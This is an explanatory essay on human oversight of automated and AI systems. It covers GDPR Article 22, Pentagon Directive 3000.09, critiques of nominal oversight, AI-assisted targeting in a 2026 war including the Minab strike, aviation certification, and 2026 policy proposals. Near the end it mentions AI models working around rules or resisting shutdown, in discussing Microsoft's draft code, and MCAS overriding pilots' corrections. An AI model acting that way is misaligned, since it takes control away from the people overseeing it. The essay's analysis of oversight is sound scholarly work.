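An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

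The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, expect that most AI systems will involve a person in some way and so escape this protection, even if outsiders know almost nothing about what that person does.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have owed the applicant the protections of Article 22.

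This is a better test than asking whether a person signed the refusal, because it depends on how the person used the score. If bank clerks almost never depart from a score, the score effectively determines the decision. But the court did not say how much reliance is too much, and clerks may follow a score closely because it is accurate. A regulator would also need to know whether the clerks had the information and authority to decide differently.

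### The Pentagon's directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the military to design weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that the directive doesn't contain.

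The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the directive's three categories:

| Category | What the operator does | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | selects the targets that the weapon engages | in the loop |
| Operator-supervised | watches and can halt an engagement | on the loop |
| Autonomous | activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets itself | out of the loop |

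All three are allowed. Human judgement can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each target.

The directive is stricter about the weapon. The military must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request input from an operator. The armed services must also certify that operators have the necessary training.

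Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attacks. The exemption for supervised weapons appears to cover missile defences such as Patriot. Patriot's attacks on friendly forces show that supervision alone doesn't make such weapons safe.

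On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and it is not publicly clear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum also called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

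### Can a required overseer make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, as Wilson and colleagues quote him. His argument has four steps:

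1. A government accepts that an algorithm may be wrong or unfair.
2. It requires human oversight as the safeguard.
3. The overseers can't reliably find the errors.
4. The safeguard still makes the algorithm look acceptable, and the agency can blame the overseers when something goes wrong.

How much harm this does depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, a weak check may do little harm. If it would have had to prove that the algorithm was good enough by itself, the rule has replaced that requirement with a weak check.

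Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm, which supports the third step. But a minority did better, and so did the child-abuse call workers who distrusted faulty scores. People can therefore oversee some algorithms in some conditions, and Green's remedy allows for this. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

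The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even though they may have had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

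The Tempe crash fits her description well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The operator deserved some of the blame, but the criminal case did not hold Uber responsible for relying on one person's attention or for delaying the car's emergency response.

Blame doesn't always fall on the person closest to the failure. Investigators found that the control system had caused the Gripen crashes, and the NTSB strongly criticised Uber. But accident investigators have the time and expertise to examine a whole system, and nobody investigates that thoroughly when a clerk wrongly refuses a benefit.

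### What oversight is for

One reply to Green is that oversight serves purposes other than accuracy. Someone who is accountable for a decision may take more care over it. A person who has lost a benefit because of a database error needs to be able to explain the mistake to someone. Some people also think it is degrading for a machine alone to decide a prison sentence, even if it makes fewer errors than a judge.

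These are good reasons to involve an official, but only one who can change the decision. Otherwise the applicant has nobody to persuade, and holding the official accountable is unfair. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn against oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is for. Lawmakers assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after the Fitts list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They propose that rules name the person's role and that designers then give the person what the role requires. They distinguish nine roles, including these six (the right-hand column adds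 examples of what each might require):

| Role | What the person might need |
|---|---|
| Correct errors | information the machine lacks |
| Take over in a failure | recent practice and early warning |
| Give reasons for a decision | access to the evidence behind it |
| Protect the dignity of those affected | time to hear them |
| Bear responsibility | real power to refuse |
| Slow the process down | protection from pressure to hurry |

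Naming the role also shows when one person has incompatible jobs. Someone assigned to slow decisions down should not also be the emergency backup, who has to act quickly. And if a hospital says its radiologists are there to correct errors, a regulator can check how many they correct.

Gaube and colleagues also describe overseers who study a system's results over days or weeks, rather than intervening in individual decisions, and can have the system retrained. They act too late to stop a single error, but they can find patterns that nobody would notice in one case.

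### A thousand targets in a day

War makes it very hard to keep the final decision with a human. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Several people can work at once, so the rate does not prove that nobody considered each target. This table shows how many people would have to be deciding at any moment to approve 1,000 targets in a day.

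| Time spent on each target | People needed at any moment |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 7 |
| 1 hour | 42 |
| 8 hours | 333 |

A large military could spend an hour reviewing each target, and planners may have reviewed many targets before the war began. The important facts are therefore how many people approved strikes, how long they spent on each one and what they could see.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check its claim or the officials' accounts.

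If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, more time for review might not have helped on its own. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target files are out of date. Reviewers who check each target only against its own file will approve all ten, however long they look. If they must also check an image from the past few days, and the image reveals the error in 80% of cases, they will still approve two.

Commanders could also spend more time on the riskiest targets, as the Swedish screening trial did with mammograms. If 50 of the 1,000 targets were close to civilians and each of these took four hours to review, while the others took five minutes each, 12 people working at any moment would be enough. But commanders would have to sort the targets using a separate map of schools and hospitals, because a school listed in its file as a military building would otherwise end up in the five-minute group.

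A final human decision can thus mean either a formal authorisation, which takes seconds, or an independent check of what is at the target and who might be killed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Both statements can be true, because the first does not specify what the human checked.

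Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that people still apply it to drones and missiles, not to the software that chooses their targets. If a person clicks to accept a target that software recommends, that click satisfies the rule, and the missile counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That would still leave out software that waits for a person's approval. If the department also treated such software as a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive's requirements for realistic testing and trained operators would apply, but its requirement for senior review would not.

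### Certifying the pilot and aircraft together

Besides requiring pilots to be present, American and European rules for large airliners require the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the cockpit equipment, including when they use several systems together. Pilots must be able to control the aircraft without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The regulator also considers workload when it sets the minimum crew, and airline pilots must pass regular checks.

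Testing the operator and the system together matters because some failures occur only when the two interact. Testing the Enterprise and its pilot separately would not have revealed the oscillation.

Certification can still go badly wrong, as it did with the 737 MAX. But Boeing had committed to a figure for pilots' reaction time, so investigators could compare it with how long real crews took to react. If the rule had only required a pilot to be present, investigators would have had no figure to check.

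Regulators could test the oversight of AI in a similar way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers attended a course. An experiment would give the overseers a normal workload with planted errors, then count the errors they caught and the correct answers they changed to wrong ones. If they caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 40% to 60%, which is precise enough to detect very weak oversight.

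The main objection is cost. Airliners are expensive and stay in service for decades, whereas a company may update its AI every few weeks, and each hospital that uses it has different staff and patients. Testing every combination of version and hospital would be impractical. As a reasonable compromise, developers could test each major version with typical users, and the organisations that use it could plant occasional errors in their own work. Small organisations could share their results.

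### Proposals from 2026

American senators want to write the Pentagon's wording into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what this judgement would involve. The bill would also require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. These reporting requirements may achieve more than the wording about judgement, because they would give Congress evidence on how well the weapons and their operators perform.

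Senator Markey has called for legislation on the remote operators of driverless cars. Rules on licences and location would help ensure that a qualified person responds, but they would not show whether there are enough operators for an emergency. Finding that out would require a law that makes companies report how often their cars send requests for help and how long those requests take to be answered. The companies have refused to disclose at least some of this information.

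Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires AI models to put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. In the MAX, MCAS kept undoing the pilots' corrections. A model that followed Microsoft's code would stop when told to, though the operator would still have to notice in time that something was wrong.

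In a statement from his office on 30 November, titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could sign a general promise of human control and then meet it with approvals that are only a formality. Independent checks would be harder to satisfy this way, provided the checkers are allowed to test the operators as well as the machines.
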